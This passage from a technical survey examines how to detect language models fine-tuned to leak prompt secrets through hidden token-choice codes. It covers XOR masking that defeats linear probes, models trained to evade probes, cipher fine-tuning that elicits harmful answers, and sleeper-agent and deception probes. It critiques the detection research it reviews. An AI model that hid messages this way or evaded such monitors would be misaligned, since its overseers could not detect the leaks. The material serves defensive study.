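| Base | Base | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Base | Modified | – | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Modified | Base | – | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Modified | Modified | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A real result would probably fall in between. The weights should matter at least at the last layer, because the modified model has to compute which half of the vocabulary its next token should come from. It may do this even when it processes the base model's text, and then a bit probe should still succeed at that layer. At earlier layers, most of the embedding probe's gap could come from the text.

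Neither paper reports this test. The follow-up comes closer, because Westphal and colleagues computed the thresholds for their later experiments by running the base model in teacher-forced mode, but they don't say which text they used. If the text contained the message, as the training examples or the modified model's answers would, the threshold already accounts for the text's effect, and any gap above it comes from the weights. With ordinary text, the gap could come from the text or the weights.

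A gap that comes from the text is still useful to a defender who only wants to know whether the model leaks. The base model can't make a secret readable from unrelated text, so if its score rises when it reads the suspect model's answers, those answers must reveal something about the secret. The cause may be innocent, such as a story about a character named after the code, but the defender can check for that.

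Such a result would also let defenders test models they can only reach over the internet. A defender could send prompts to such a model, feed its answers to a trusted open model and fit the probe to the trusted model's activations. Westphal and colleagues list detection from outputs alone as an open problem, and the two-by-two test would show whether this approach could help solve it. The base model would have to read the answers without the prompt, or with a prompt containing a different secret, so that the probe could recover the true secret only from the answers.

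### What the defender has to have

The comparison takes little computing power, which is its easiest requirement to meet. A thousand 32-token answers from each model total 64,000 tokens, and fitting the regressions is quick.

The defender needs a trustworthy copy of the suspect model's exact parent. If someone tampered with the supposed base in the same way, the gap will be close to zero and the comparison will miss the tampering. If the base is an earlier version of the true parent, or the attacker started from somebody else's harmless fine-tune, the gap will also include changes from harmless training. A defender without the exact parent could compare the suspect with several other fine-tunes of the same model family, though nobody seems to have tried this with probes for secrets.

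The defender also needs the activations of both models, which a customer of a commercial service usually can't get.

Finally, the defender has to guess the label and format that trigger the model, so finding no gap is only weak evidence that nothing is hidden in it. Trying more labels and prompt styles makes a miss less likely but a false positive more likely. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time.

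## Masked messages and secrets that linear probes miss

Activations can contain a secret that no linear probe can read. The simplest case uses *exclusive-or* (XOR), an operation on two bits that gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Senders have long used XOR to disguise messages, combining each message bit with a bit from a *mask* and sending the result.

| Message bit | Mask bit | Sent bit |
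|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the mask bits are coin tosses, the sent bit is 1 half the time whatever the message bit is, so by itself it reveals nothing about the message. The mask bit alone reveals nothing either. But anyone who has both can XOR them and get the message bit back. In the follow-up paper, Westphal and colleagues use XOR to illustrate *synergy*, the information that two variables A and B give about a third, Y, only in combination:

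synergy = I(Y; A, B) − I(Y; A) − I(Y; B)

Here I is mutual information. For XOR with random inputs, the synergy is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, which is all the information the inputs carry about the output.

A linear rule for XOR would need weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant c such that w₁a + w₂b + c is positive when the output is 1 and not when it is 0. The two middle rows of the table require w₂ + c > 0 and w₁ + c > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. The first and last rows require c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0, which is a contradiction. No such weights exist, and the best linear rule gets three of the four rows right. Linear regression does worse. In the programming exercise *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks*, a regression fitted to the four rows has weights of zero and predicts 0.5 every time. A linear rule lacks the product term in a XOR b = a + b − 2ab.

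The same problem has come up in a real network, where linear probes could read one input to an XOR but not the result. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes experiments on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A stone's colour is the XOR of whose stone it is and whose turn it is, or the opposite of that XOR, depending on how the bits are assigned.

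Lee and colleagues also list features that models store in other shapes, such as a circle for the days of the week. A circle is less of an obstacle to a linear probe, because a straight line can separate any one day from the other six.

### The masking test

In their first paper, Westphal and colleagues used XOR to test whether probes still work when the text contains no message that a decoder could read. They converted each secret S into 32 bits b(S) as before, and then masked these with 32 more bits k(S), computed from the same secret:

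sent bits = b(S) ⊕ k(S)

The symbol ⊕ means bitwise XOR. Each mask bit depends on which side of a random plane one letter's embedding lies on. Every bit has its own plane, and the bits cycle through the four letters, so the first letter determines mask bits 1, 5, 9 and so on.

The researchers masked both the ASCII code and the embedding code, and used the embedding split of the vocabulary each time. These are the last-layer scores on unfamiliar prompts, with 95% margins where they are not close to zero:

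| Code and measure | Llama base | Llama LoRA | Llama full | Ministral base | Ministral LoRA | Ministral full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII, bit accuracy | 67 ± 4% | 99% | 97 ± 1% | 64 ± 5% | 99% | 72 ± 4% |
| ASCII, cosine | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.52 ± 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.24 ± 0.01 |
| Embedding, bit accuracy | 61 ± 3% | 63 ± 3% | 64 ± 4% | 60 ± 4% | 66 ± 5% | 59 ± 3% |
| Embedding, cosine | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.22 ± 0.01 |

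Westphal and colleagues count a detection when the modified model's whole interval lies above the base model's. By this standard, the embedding probe succeeds in six of eight cases and the bit probes in three. Both of the embedding probe's failures occur on Ministral with full fine-tuning.

The standard is stricter than an ordinary test of a difference. Under ASCII, Ministral with full fine-tuning beats its base by 8 points of bit accuracy. If the errors are independent, the margin of error on that difference is √(4² + 5²), or about 6.4 points, so the bit probes would have a fourth success under an ordinary test.

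The bit probes also failed on the embedding code without a mask, so the mask is probably not why they fail on it here. Where the probes succeed, each one predicts the masked bit that its token carries, so they haven't removed the mask. The model has to compute this bit with an XOR before it can choose a token from the correct half of the vocabulary, and the result can be linearly readable by the last layer.

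*Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy network in which a linear readout can recover either an input or the XOR of two inputs. Reading the XOR requires weights about 2.4 times as large overall, so a probe with a penalty on large weights will tend to favour the plain input.

### Can anyone decode the masked text?

Westphal and colleagues argue that nobody can decode the masked messages from the text alone. A recipient needs k(S) to remove the mask and needs the secret to compute k(S).

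Anyone who has the key, meaning the planes that define the mask and the code, can easily break this circle by computing the masked bits of all 456,976 possible secrets in advance and looking up which secret matches the bits in the text. There are about 4.3 billion strings of 32 bits, so two secrets will rarely share one. If the text has a wrong bit or two, the closest match will often still be the right secret. The masked scheme therefore works as a channel for short secrets, but it takes more work. The search would take too long for long secrets, which the experiments don't include.

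A defender without the key can't do this search, and the researchers report that masking makes the text much harder for standard classifiers to decode. The test is still useful because it shows that the embedding probe can reveal a hidden channel in a model whose text the defender can't decode. But the test doesn't isolate a signal that exists only inside the model, since the sent bits still identify the secret almost uniquely.

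Some of this information is even linear, because some sent bits depend on only one letter. The first letter's code fills bits 1 to 8, and the first letter also supplies the mask for bits 1 and 5, so those two sent bits depend on that letter alone. Each of the other letters also masks two of its own bits, which makes 8 of the 32. In ASCII, 12 bits of the code never vary, so the sent bit at those positions is either the mask bit or its opposite, and depends only on the letter that supplies the mask. Three bits are in both groups, so 17 of the 32 masked ASCII bits depend on a single letter.

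This could also help explain why the base models' bit accuracy is a few points higher with ASCII than with the embedding code. A base model sends no message, but if its activations contain some linear information about each letter, a probe can more easily use it to predict a bit that depends on one letter than a bit that depends on an XOR of two.

If the letter embeddings vary equally in 25 directions, a linear function of the sent bits could reach a cosine of at most about √(17/100) = 0.41 for ASCII and √(8/100) = 0.28 for the embedding code. The other bits mix two letters and add almost nothing to a linear prediction of either.

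The Ministral model trained with LoRA on the masked embedding code scored 0.51, compared with 0.25 for its base model. After the same correction for the number of examples as before, a linear probe could explain about 43% of the variance in the secret embedding from the modified model's activations and 19% from the base model's. The single-letter bits could account for at most 8 points of this 24-point increase, so the rest must come from something else in the activations or the wording.

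The letters themselves are one plausible source. To compute the XOR of bits from two letters, the model has to bring information about both to the position where it writes, and that information may remain readable even though the result is masked. For Llama with LoRA, however, the same calculation gives a rise of only about 7 points, from 27% to 34%, which the single-letter bits alone could explain.

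### A probe with a hidden layer

A small neural network can compute XOR. It needs only two hidden units with the function r(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise:

a XOR b = r(a + b) − 2r(a + b − 1)

The follow-up therefore adds a *neural probe* alongside the ridge regression. It predicts the same secret embedding from the same 256 components of the activations, but through a hidden layer of 256 units. If the target has 128 components, as in the first paper, the neural probe has about 99,000 parameters, three times as many as the ridge regression. Westphal and colleagues train it for 150 passes through the data without a penalty on large weights, so it may overfit more easily. It also can't recover any information lost in the reduction to 256 components.

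The neural probe and the ridge regression each flag four of the five models that had not been trained to evade probes. The ridge regression misses Qwen3 14B, and the neural probe misses Llama 8B. A neural network can represent any linear function of its inputs over the range of the data, so a lack of expressive power can't explain why the neural probe missed Llama. The probe could have overfitted, or Llama's score may have been close to the threshold at one of the four layers.

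Together, the two probes flag all five models. But a defender who acts whenever either probe flags a model also gets the false alarms of both. If each has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate can be as high as 10%. With only five models, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 48% to 100%.

Other research is mixed on how often nonlinear probes find something that linear ones miss. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) compares the two on models that process speech, at 19 layers where a linear probe seemed most likely to miss something. The nonlinear probe, a neural network also with 256 hidden units, did one point worse than the linear probe on average, with results ranging from 4.1 points worse to 0.4 points better.

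*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tests whether a model's answer can be read from its activations in 72 combinations of models and tasks. Two methods that translate activations into words through the model's own output matrix recovered the answer in 62 of them. A neural probe recovered it in five of the remaining ten. In one of those five, the probe's top ten guesses included the right answer 91% of the time, compared with 8% for the two simpler methods and 35% for the same probe trained on shuffled labels. But the simpler methods aren't fitted to the task the way a linear probe is, so a linear probe might also have recovered the answer in some of those five.

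The researchers in that study discarded six other results because the neural probe scored well on the shuffled labels as well as the real ones. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns, like Hewitt and Liang, that a very flexible probe can produce a high score by itself. Comparing the modified model with its base reduces this risk.

The follow-up also reports that training against probes lowered both probes' scores to the base model's level on at least one tracked layer in all five models. One such layer is enough to clear a model under the every-layer rule, so the secret may still be readable at the other three layers of a model that wasn't flagged. The paper graphs the scores for each layer but gives no verdicts under a less strict rule. Widening the neural probe rarely helped, and a very wide one changed the verdict only for Phi-4.

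### Prompts from a single template

To detect these models, Westphal and colleagues change the test prompts and keep the same probes. If a model disguises a secret by combining it with something that changes from prompt to prompt, a defender can try to hold that thing constant. The XOR table shows why this could work. When the mask bit is 0, the sent bit equals the message bit, and when the mask bit is 1, the sent bit is the opposite. A linear rule can handle either case and fails only when the mask varies.

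In the follow-up's theory, that thing is the wording of the prompt. People can phrase the same request in many ways, and the researchers call this freedom *slack*. They remove most of it by writing all the test prompts from one template, such as "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", and changing only the bracketed words, which set the topic.

The theory divides a model's activations into a part N, which depends only on the wording of the prompt, and a part M, which contains everything else. S is the secret and C is the visible content of the answer. The second of the paper's two theorems has three assumptions, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits:

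1. M determines the content of the answer: H(C | M) = 0.
2. All the activations together determine the secret, except for at most δ bits: H(S | M, N, C) ≤ δ.
3. Once M and C are known, at most η bits of uncertainty remain about N, and η is small: H(N | M, C) ≤ η, where η < H(S | C) − δ.

The theorem concludes that

D_KL( P(M | S = s, C = c) ‖ P(M_base | C = c) ) > 0

for a set of secrets s and contents c that has a positive probability of occurring. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if two distributions are identical. In words, if the model still sends the secret and the wording leaves too little freedom to disguise it, then M can't look exactly as it does in the base model.

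The proof is short. The uncertainty about the secret given M and C can't exceed the uncertainty about the secret and N together, so

H(S | M, C) ≤ H(N | M, C) + H(S | M, N, C) ≤ η + δ

Subtracting this from the uncertainty about the secret before anyone looks at M gives

I(S; M | C) ≥ H(S | C) − η − δ > 0

So M must contain some information about the secret even without N. The paper shows that the average divergence is the sum of this information and a second term, which measures how much M differs from the base model for reasons unrelated to the secret. Innocent fine-tuning can also make the second term positive, so the bound on the information is more useful to a defender than the divergence.

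### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that M contains information about the secret, but not that a probe can read it. In the experiments, a secret of four printable characters has log₂ 95⁴ = 26.3 bits. About 70% of secrets arrived intact and most of the others were off by only a bit or two, so δ would be roughly 3 bits. If the content of the answer reveals nothing about the secret, η has to be below 23.3 bits for the theorem to apply.

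Each test uses 2,000 prompts. Even if they are all worded differently, choosing one of them involves only log₂ 2,000 ≈ 11 bits, so η can't be more than 11. Under the paper's own assumptions, the theorem therefore also applies to the varied prompts on which both probes failed, and M must contain at least 26.3 − 11 − 3 = 12.3 bits about the secret for those prompts. With a single template, η is close to zero and the minimum rises to about 23 bits.

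The number of examples may better explain the template's effect. If each wording disguises the secret differently, a probe trained on 1,600 different wordings gets only one example of each disguise and can't learn any of them. With a single wording, all 1,600 examples share the same disguise and help the probe learn it. Westphal and colleagues similarly note that a detector with access to N would need many more samples.

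Another possible explanation is that a template, like a single fixed prompt, leaves more of the probes' 256 components free to reflect the secret. The secret may have been linearly readable all along, but in directions that the reduction to 256 components discarded. One could test this by repeating the experiment on varied prompts, using either more components or a ridge regression on all the activation values. If the secret became readable, the template would be correcting a limitation of the probe rather than undoing a disguise.

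The experiment can't test the theorem's assumptions directly because nobody can measure M and N separately in a real model. It only shows whether the probe scores rise, and all of these explanations predict that they will.

### The sweep from 250 to 2,000 template prompts

The researchers vary the number of prompts that follow a template in a batch of 2,000, from 250 to the whole batch in steps of 250. The rest come from the varied set. At each step they fit new probes and test them on a fifth of the batch, once for the modified model and once for its base. They run each test three times. According to the appendix, each run uses a different template, but the main text describes 6,000 prompts from a single template.

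The modified models' scores rise as the share of template prompts grows. With enough template prompts, the scores separate clearly from the base models' scores in all five cases, for both the ridge regression and the neural probe. The paper shows this only in graphs, so the size of the gap is hard to compare with the first paper's results.

The shape of the rise is also hard to interpret. The appendix lists the template prompts first in each batch, and in the researchers' training runs the test set is the last fifth of the data. If they did the same here without shuffling, the test set would contain no template prompts until a batch had more than 1,600 of them. This doesn't affect the result for 2,000 template prompts, because every prompt in that batch follows the template.

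A rise in the score would mean little if the template had changed what the model sends, so the researchers also decoded the text. The models trained against probes sent almost as many secrets intact as before.

| Model | Bit accuracy, varied prompts | Bit accuracy, template prompts | Exact match, varied prompts | Exact match, template prompts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 98.7% | 98.7% | 70.1% | 69.2% (67.7–70.6) |
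| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 98.8% | 72.7% | 72.7% (66.3–79.1) |
| Ministral 8B | 99.1% | 99.0% | 79.2% | 77.3% (76.8–77.7) |
| Qwen3 14B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 68.3% | 66.1% (62.9–69.3) |
| Phi-4 14B | 98.2% | 97.9% | 58.2% | 52.3% (49.3–55.4) |

Phi-4 has the largest drop, but still sends more than half of its secrets without an error. The theorem's second assumption therefore remains reasonable on template prompts. The result also rules out the possibility that probe scores were higher because the models sent their messages more accurately when the prompts were uniform.

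The defender has to run the base model on the same template prompts, because narrower prompts can make a secret easier to read in any model, as the run with one fixed prompt and varying secrets showed. Suppose that on the template, the cosine rises from 0.20 to 0.35 for a base model and to 0.36 for a suspect model. A threshold set on varied prompts would flag the suspect model, even though the gap between the two models is only 0.01.

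The comparison also suggests that a defender can narrow the prompts too far. If both the wording and the topic are fixed, the secret may be so readable in the base model that there is little room for a gap. The template keeps the topics varied, which seems to be a workable compromise for these five models. The best amount of variation for other models is unknown.

Westphal and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one attack and one defence in detail, and that the results may not generalise. They also call their divergence an imperfect measure of whether a model is detectable. It covers only M, while a real detector has access to all the activations, including N. Even if M looked exactly like the base model's, the best possible guesser with all the activations would name the right secret at least 2^(−δ) of the time, which is one time in eight if δ is 3 bits. The theory's limits on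 a defender therefore apply to detectors that can't use the wording, and a strong enough detector might not need the template.

Westphal and colleagues also leave open how well the attack works when users publish only part of an answer.

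## Other ways to compare a modified model with its base

The bit and embedding probes test whether a model's activations reveal a particular secret. A defender can also look for tampering without choosing a secret first, by comparing the text the two models produce, fitting a probe that recognizes a type of behaviour, or subtracting the base model's activations from the modified model's. Each approach can find things that a probe for secrets can't, but most would have difficulty detecting a model that leaks a random password in an otherwise ordinary answer.

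### How far the text departs from the base model

One standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token. If the base model gives token t a probability of P(t) and the modified model gives it Q(t), the divergence is

D_KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(t) log(Q(t) / P(t))

summed over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Another measure is *perplexity*, which shows how badly a model predicts a text:

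perplexity = exp(−average of log P(token))

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10 on that text.

Ordinary fine-tuning raises both measures, and Westphal and colleagues argue that a hidden message needs to add very little to either. They support this by proving a lower bound for each measure.

The proofs assume that the model always outputs its most probable token. They divide the vocabulary into n groups, so each token carries log₂ n bits. At each step, the message determines one group, and the required token is the base model's most probable token in that group. To send the message, the modified model has to make the required token the most probable token overall.

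The change with the smallest divergence pools the required token with the tokens that stand in its way. Every token in the pool gets the same value r, the geometric mean of their original probabilities. The pool takes in tokens from the most probable downwards until r stops rising, and all the other tokens keep their values. These values add up to some total Z, so the last step is to divide them all by Z. The divergence then works out as log(1/Z). If each group is equally likely to be called for, the base model's favourite token is already the right one in 1/n of cases, which gives

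E[D_KL] ≥ (n − 1)/n × E[log(1/Z)]

Westphal and colleagues illustrate this with 1,024 groups, which encode ten bits per token. The base model's most likely token has a probability of 0.5, the required token is second at 0.3, and the remaining tokens total 0.2. Then r = √(0.5 × 0.3) = 0.387, Z = 2 × 0.387 + 0.2 = 0.975, and the divergence is about 0.026 nats. They conclude that a model can hide a lot of information with a tiny shift in its output distribution.

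But with 1,024 groups, the required token is the second most likely only about once in 1,024 steps. In nearly all other cases, its group shares the remaining probability of 0.2 with about a thousand others, an average of 0.0002 per group. No token can be more probable than its group.

Suppose the required token has a probability of 0.0001. Pooling it with only the favourite gives r = 0.007, which is below 0.3, so the 0.3 token has to join the pool too. Now r = (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.0001)^(1/3) = 0.0247. If no other token is above this value, Z = 3 × 0.0247 + 0.1999 = 0.274, and the divergence is about 1.3 nats, 50 times the published figure. Over 32 tokens, the total is 41 nats instead of 0.8.

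The perplexity bound is 2^((n−1)/n), which is 1.41 for two groups and approaches 2 as the number of groups grows. The modified model reaches it by giving half of its probability to the required token and half to the base model's most likely token. This bound measures how well the modified model predicts the base model's choices, but a defender would more likely measure how well the base model predicts the modified model's text, as Westphal and colleagues do in their experiments. If the base model gave the required token a probability of 0.0001 at nearly every step, that perplexity would be close to 10,000 and very easy to detect.

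#### One bit per token

The argument is much stronger for the schemes the researchers trained, which use two groups. The base model's most likely token is in the required half about half the time, and then there is no penalty. Otherwise, the second most likely token has an even chance of being in that half. With the probabilities from the example, the minimum divergence is 0.013 nats per token. The base model's perplexity on the text would be 2.6, compared with 2.0 if it had chosen every token.

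This works only where several words would fit. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.99 and the best token in the other half has 0.001, switching the top choice to the other half requires a KL divergence of at least 2.6 nats from the base model.

The minimum also depends on a near-tie, with the required token barely ahead. If the model samples its tokens instead of always taking the most probable one, a near-tie sends the wrong bit about half the time. To send bits reliably, the model has to move almost all of its probability into the required half. If the base model gives the halves probabilities a and 1 − a, this costs on average

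½ log(1/a) + ½ log(1/(1 − a))

which is at least log 2, or 0.69 nats per token. The trained models keep almost the same bit accuracy when sampling at a temperature of 0.7, and Westphal and colleagues explain this by saying that training moves probability to the correct half as a whole. Their real divergence is therefore probably much closer to 0.69 nats than to 0.013.

They report that divergence and perplexity both rose but stayed within the range of heavy fine-tuning. They cite a 2023 paper on another training method for that range and did not measure an innocently fine-tuned model themselves. The evidence against text-based measures therefore lacks that control, as does the evidence for probes.

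The divergence figures are also hard to interpret. The paper describes generating 32 tokens from each model and comparing the two models' predictions at each position. If each model's predictions are based on its own text, they are no longer comparable once the two texts differ.

Standard benchmarks are a cruder comparison, but they sometimes reveal more. Models trained only to hide messages lost 9 to 33 points on average across four tests of knowledge and common sense. When ordinary instructions were mixed into the training, most models lost 3 to 12 points, but Ministral with full fine-tuning still lost 20 to 25. Full fine-tuning also made Ministral's text noticeably less coherent, and this is the case where probes separate the modified model from its base least clearly. A defender who ran only the probes might approve a model that would fail a routine quality check.

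#### Changing only the secret

Divergence and perplexity measure how much a model has changed, but not whether its wording depends on the secret. When each token carries one bit, the overall change can even be zero. If the two halves have equal probability under the base model and the bits look random, answers carrying many different secrets can, taken together, match the base model's distribution exactly.

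A defender could get around this by changing only the secret. The defender has the suspect model answer a prompt that contains one secret, then replaces the secret and measures the probability the model assigns to the same answer. If the model puts 97% of its probability in the correct half, each bit that differs between the secrets makes a token about 32 times less probable. Two random four-letter secrets in ASCII differ in about ten bits, so the answer's log-probability falls by about 35 nats. The base model's probability should change far less. This test needs token probabilities, but not activations or knowledge of the code. Westphal and colleagues don't report trying it. Like the probes, it would react to a model that openly repeats the secret.

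### Detecting hidden messages from text alone

Outside observers often have only the text. In *StegoGuard-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested how well a classifier does with text alone. They generated answers with two unmodified 7-billion-parameter models and used three methods to make versions that carried a hidden message. The first restricted the choice among likely tokens and encoded one bit per token, much like the schemes in this setting. The second replaced words with synonyms and encoded only one to four bits per answer. The third inserted invisible characters.

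The detector was a logistic regression on 17 features. Most of the features measure how probable the text is under two smaller language models, so the detector doesn't need access to the model that wrote the text. A separate scanner checked for invisible characters. Dimgba and Williams tested on topics that weren't in the detector's training data, using 104 answers in four versions each.

| Hidden message | AUROC | Flagged at the strict threshold |
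|---|---|---|
| Restricted token choice | 0.986 | 51 of 104 |
| Synonyms | 0.725 | 1 of 104 |
| Invisible characters | 1.000 | 104 of 104 |
| None | – | 1 of 104 |

The strict threshold was set to target a 1% false alarm rate. At a more sensitive setting, the detector caught all the messages sent by restricted token choice and about 70% of those sent using synonyms, but it also flagged 35 of the 104 clean answers.

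The result for restricted token choice suggests that text can reveal messages hidden at one bit per token fairly well, even without the base model. A defender auditing a model can also collect many answers. At the strict threshold, ten answers with such messages would produce about five flags on average, while ten clean answers would produce about 0.1.

Three differences limit how far this result applies to fine-tuned models. The detector was trained on the same hiding methods it was tested on. The senders forced each token as the model wrote, while a fine-tuned model can learn to choose words that encode the message and still fit the sentence. And the clean answers came from the same unmodified models, so the false-alarm rate doesn't measure how often the detector would flag models fine-tuned for harmless reasons.

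Dimgba and Williams also review schemes that provably leave the distribution of text unchanged. No detector could find these schemes from the text alone.

### Probes that classify behaviour

A probe can also predict how a model is behaving. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers tested "defection probes" on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. They trained a linear probe to distinguish activations from a few generic pairs of sentences, such as yes and no answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe predicted when the model would misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99, although the training examples contained neither the trigger nor the misbehaviour. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes that separate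 honest from deceptive answers by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* applies the idea to models fine-tuned to answer harmful requests in cipher. Youstra's team trained a probe on eight copies of one model, four harmless and four trained on ciphers. The probe uses only the layer-32 activations at the last token of each input.

| Cipher | Seen in the probe's training? | Probe | Prompted frontier model | Standard content filter |
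|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter substitution, familiar keys | Yes | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Letter substitution, new key | Same family | 96.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Words hidden in verse, first version | Yes | 100% | 45.8% | 0% |
| Words hidden in verse, second version | Same family | 99.3% | 80.7% | 0.2% |
| Letters as grid coordinates | New family | 99.5% | 100% | 0% |

The verse ciphers are the closest to steganography, and reading the text worked worst on them. The probe had to be trained on at least one cipher, because a version trained only on plain text generalized poorly. Each additional family of ciphers improved it further.

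It is less clear what the probe detects. The benchmark contains no harmless messages in cipher, and all the harmful training examples come from cipher-trained copies of the model, while all the harmless ones come from harmless copies. So the probe could be recognizing ciphers, or tampered copies, instead of harm. Youstra's team tried to show that the probe's direction matters by adding it to the model's activations, which made the model answer a request it normally refuses. But in the examples they print, a strong push in the opposite direction also weakened the refusal, so any large disturbance might have that effect.

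Youstra's probe worked about equally well throughout the middle of the network and got worse only near the beginning and end, while the bit probes for hidden secrets work best at the last layer. This makes sense if a model computes the meaning of a request well before it computes its next token.

As it stands, this probe would probably miss a leaked password, because a question about mooring a sailboat and a helpful answer contain nothing harmful, even if the answer's wording encodes a secret. A probe for deception might not detect it either, since a model can learn to choose tokens from one half of the vocabulary without representing this as lying.

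The design could still help detect hidden secrets. A defender could fine-tune one base model many times, sometimes to hide secrets and sometimes for harmless tasks, and fit one probe to tell the two kinds of copy apart. Recognizing tampered copies is the defender's goal here, and the harmless copies would provide the controls that the detection gap lacks. The cipher results give some reason to hope that such a probe would work on unfamiliar codes, but all the copies in those experiments came from the same base model, and the experiments did not include an attacker who adapts to the probe.

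### Subtracting the base model's activations

Instead of fitting a probe to each model, a defender can feed both models the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other:

δ = h(modified) − h(base)

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the activations of base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They used only the middle layer and the first five tokens of each sample, and averaged the differences separately for each token position.

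They interpreted these average vectors in two main ways. First, they inserted a vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and recorded which tokens it predicted. For a model fine-tuned to express a love of cats, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Second, they added the vector to the model's activations while it wrote, which made its answers more related to the subject of the fine-tuning. For example, its answer to a question about baristas and physicists mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

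The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts, and others gave harmful advice or played a word-guessing game. An AI agent that had the activation differences and could ask the models five questions identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent with only the differences did so in 82% of cases, and one that could ask 50 questions but had no differences did so in 39%.

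This method also depends less on having the exact base model. On ten of the models, the agent did about as well when the comparison used an ancestor from before chat training instead of the immediate parent. A defender who can't find a suspect model's exact parent might therefore still learn something from the comparison.

Minder and colleagues warn that such results may not hold for ordinary models. All the examples in a narrow training set share a subject, so the model can lower its error by always favouring that subject. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that reflects this bias with the base model's, predictions got worse on the training data, but for two of three models they got better on ordinary web text, which suggests overfitting. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agent could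 no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. They conclude that narrowly trained test models are poor stand-ins for models with more varied training.

The average difference has a more basic limitation for a model that hides secrets given in its prompts, because it contains only what training changed in the same way for every input. The secret differs from prompt to prompt, so its effect averages out, and the web text contains no secret.

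The average could still reveal the label, such as "secret" or "key", that the defender has to know before probing for secrets. All the hidden-message examples contain such a label, so it might show up among the predicted tokens. Neither paper on hidden secrets tests this. In their mixed training sets, Westphal and colleagues include one ordinary example for every three with a hidden message, which might be enough to weaken the trace.

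### Secrets that the model itself has learned

Several papers recover a secret that the model learned in training and refuses to state. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 copies of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to play a guessing game. Each copy gives hints about one secret word but never says it. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the training data, so the model must infer it from the example hints.

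The researchers applied the unembedding matrix to the layer 32 activations while each model gave hints, and averaged the resulting token probabilities over the answer. The secret word ranked first on at least one of ten prompts for 35% of the models, and in the top five for 75%. But a second language model guessed the word for 95% of the models from the hints alone, without using the activations.

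Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) set harder tests in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. Some of their models answer as if the user is a man, or as if the user is a woman, but deny knowing the user's gender. Another follows encoded instructions in the prompt. For the word and gender models, they added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data, because the interpretability methods had been unrealistically effective on an earlier series of models trained without it.

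A small language model then tried to guess the secret, first from one answer alone, then with help from the activations. The table shows the best of four methods for each secret. For the word and the instruction, the best method lists the tokens whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the activation. For gender, it uses descriptions of features from a sparse autoencoder.

| Secret | Answer alone | With the modified model's activations | With the base model's activations |
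|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 42% | 85% | 30% |
| User's gender | 52% | 85% | 50% |
| Encoded instruction (score out of 100) | 24 | 49 | 27 |

The base model's activations don't help with the word or the gender, because the base model never learned the secret. The encoded instruction is the closest parallel to a leaked password, because both models read it in the prompt. The base model can partly decode it, and its activations help slightly. The difference between 49 and 27 is another detection gap with a base score above the uninformed level.

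When the researchers asked for the secret directly and the model refused, they could recover the user's gender from its activations in up to 87% of cases, but the secret word in only about 4%. A model may not need to represent the word in order to refuse. They recovered the gender at least 95% of the time without access to activations by starting the model's reply for it or having it write the user's side of the conversation.

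Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, replaced trained interpretability tools with a search. They stored 26 million activations from ordinary documents together with the surrounding text. An AI agent then looked up the stored activations most similar to the one under investigation and identified what their texts had in common. This method found the secret word, or a closely related one, in 73% of attempts on 20 guessing-game models. A language model trained to answer questions about activations reached 80%, and a sparse autoencoder reached 51%. To identify the user's gender, the agent built a linear direction from pairs of contrasting sentences and was right 94% of the time.

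The 73% isn't comparable with the figures of Cywiński and colleagues, because it counts related words as correct, such as "music" for "song". The 20 models also appear to be the first series, trained without unrelated chat, which would make the task easier. Balasubramanian and Feizi got similar results with raw activations and with the base model's activations subtracted, though subtraction did slightly better. A defender without the base model would therefore do almost as well on this task.

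These methods look for knowledge stored in the weights. A model that leaks passwords stores only the rule for encoding them, while the password itself comes from the user. Getting the model to state the password would prove nothing, because the defender put it in the prompt, and the base model could repeat it too. A random string is also harder than a common noun to identify from a list of similar tokens or texts.

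### The methods compared

The table describes each method as applied to a model that hides secrets from its prompts.

| Method | What the defender needs | What it finds | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
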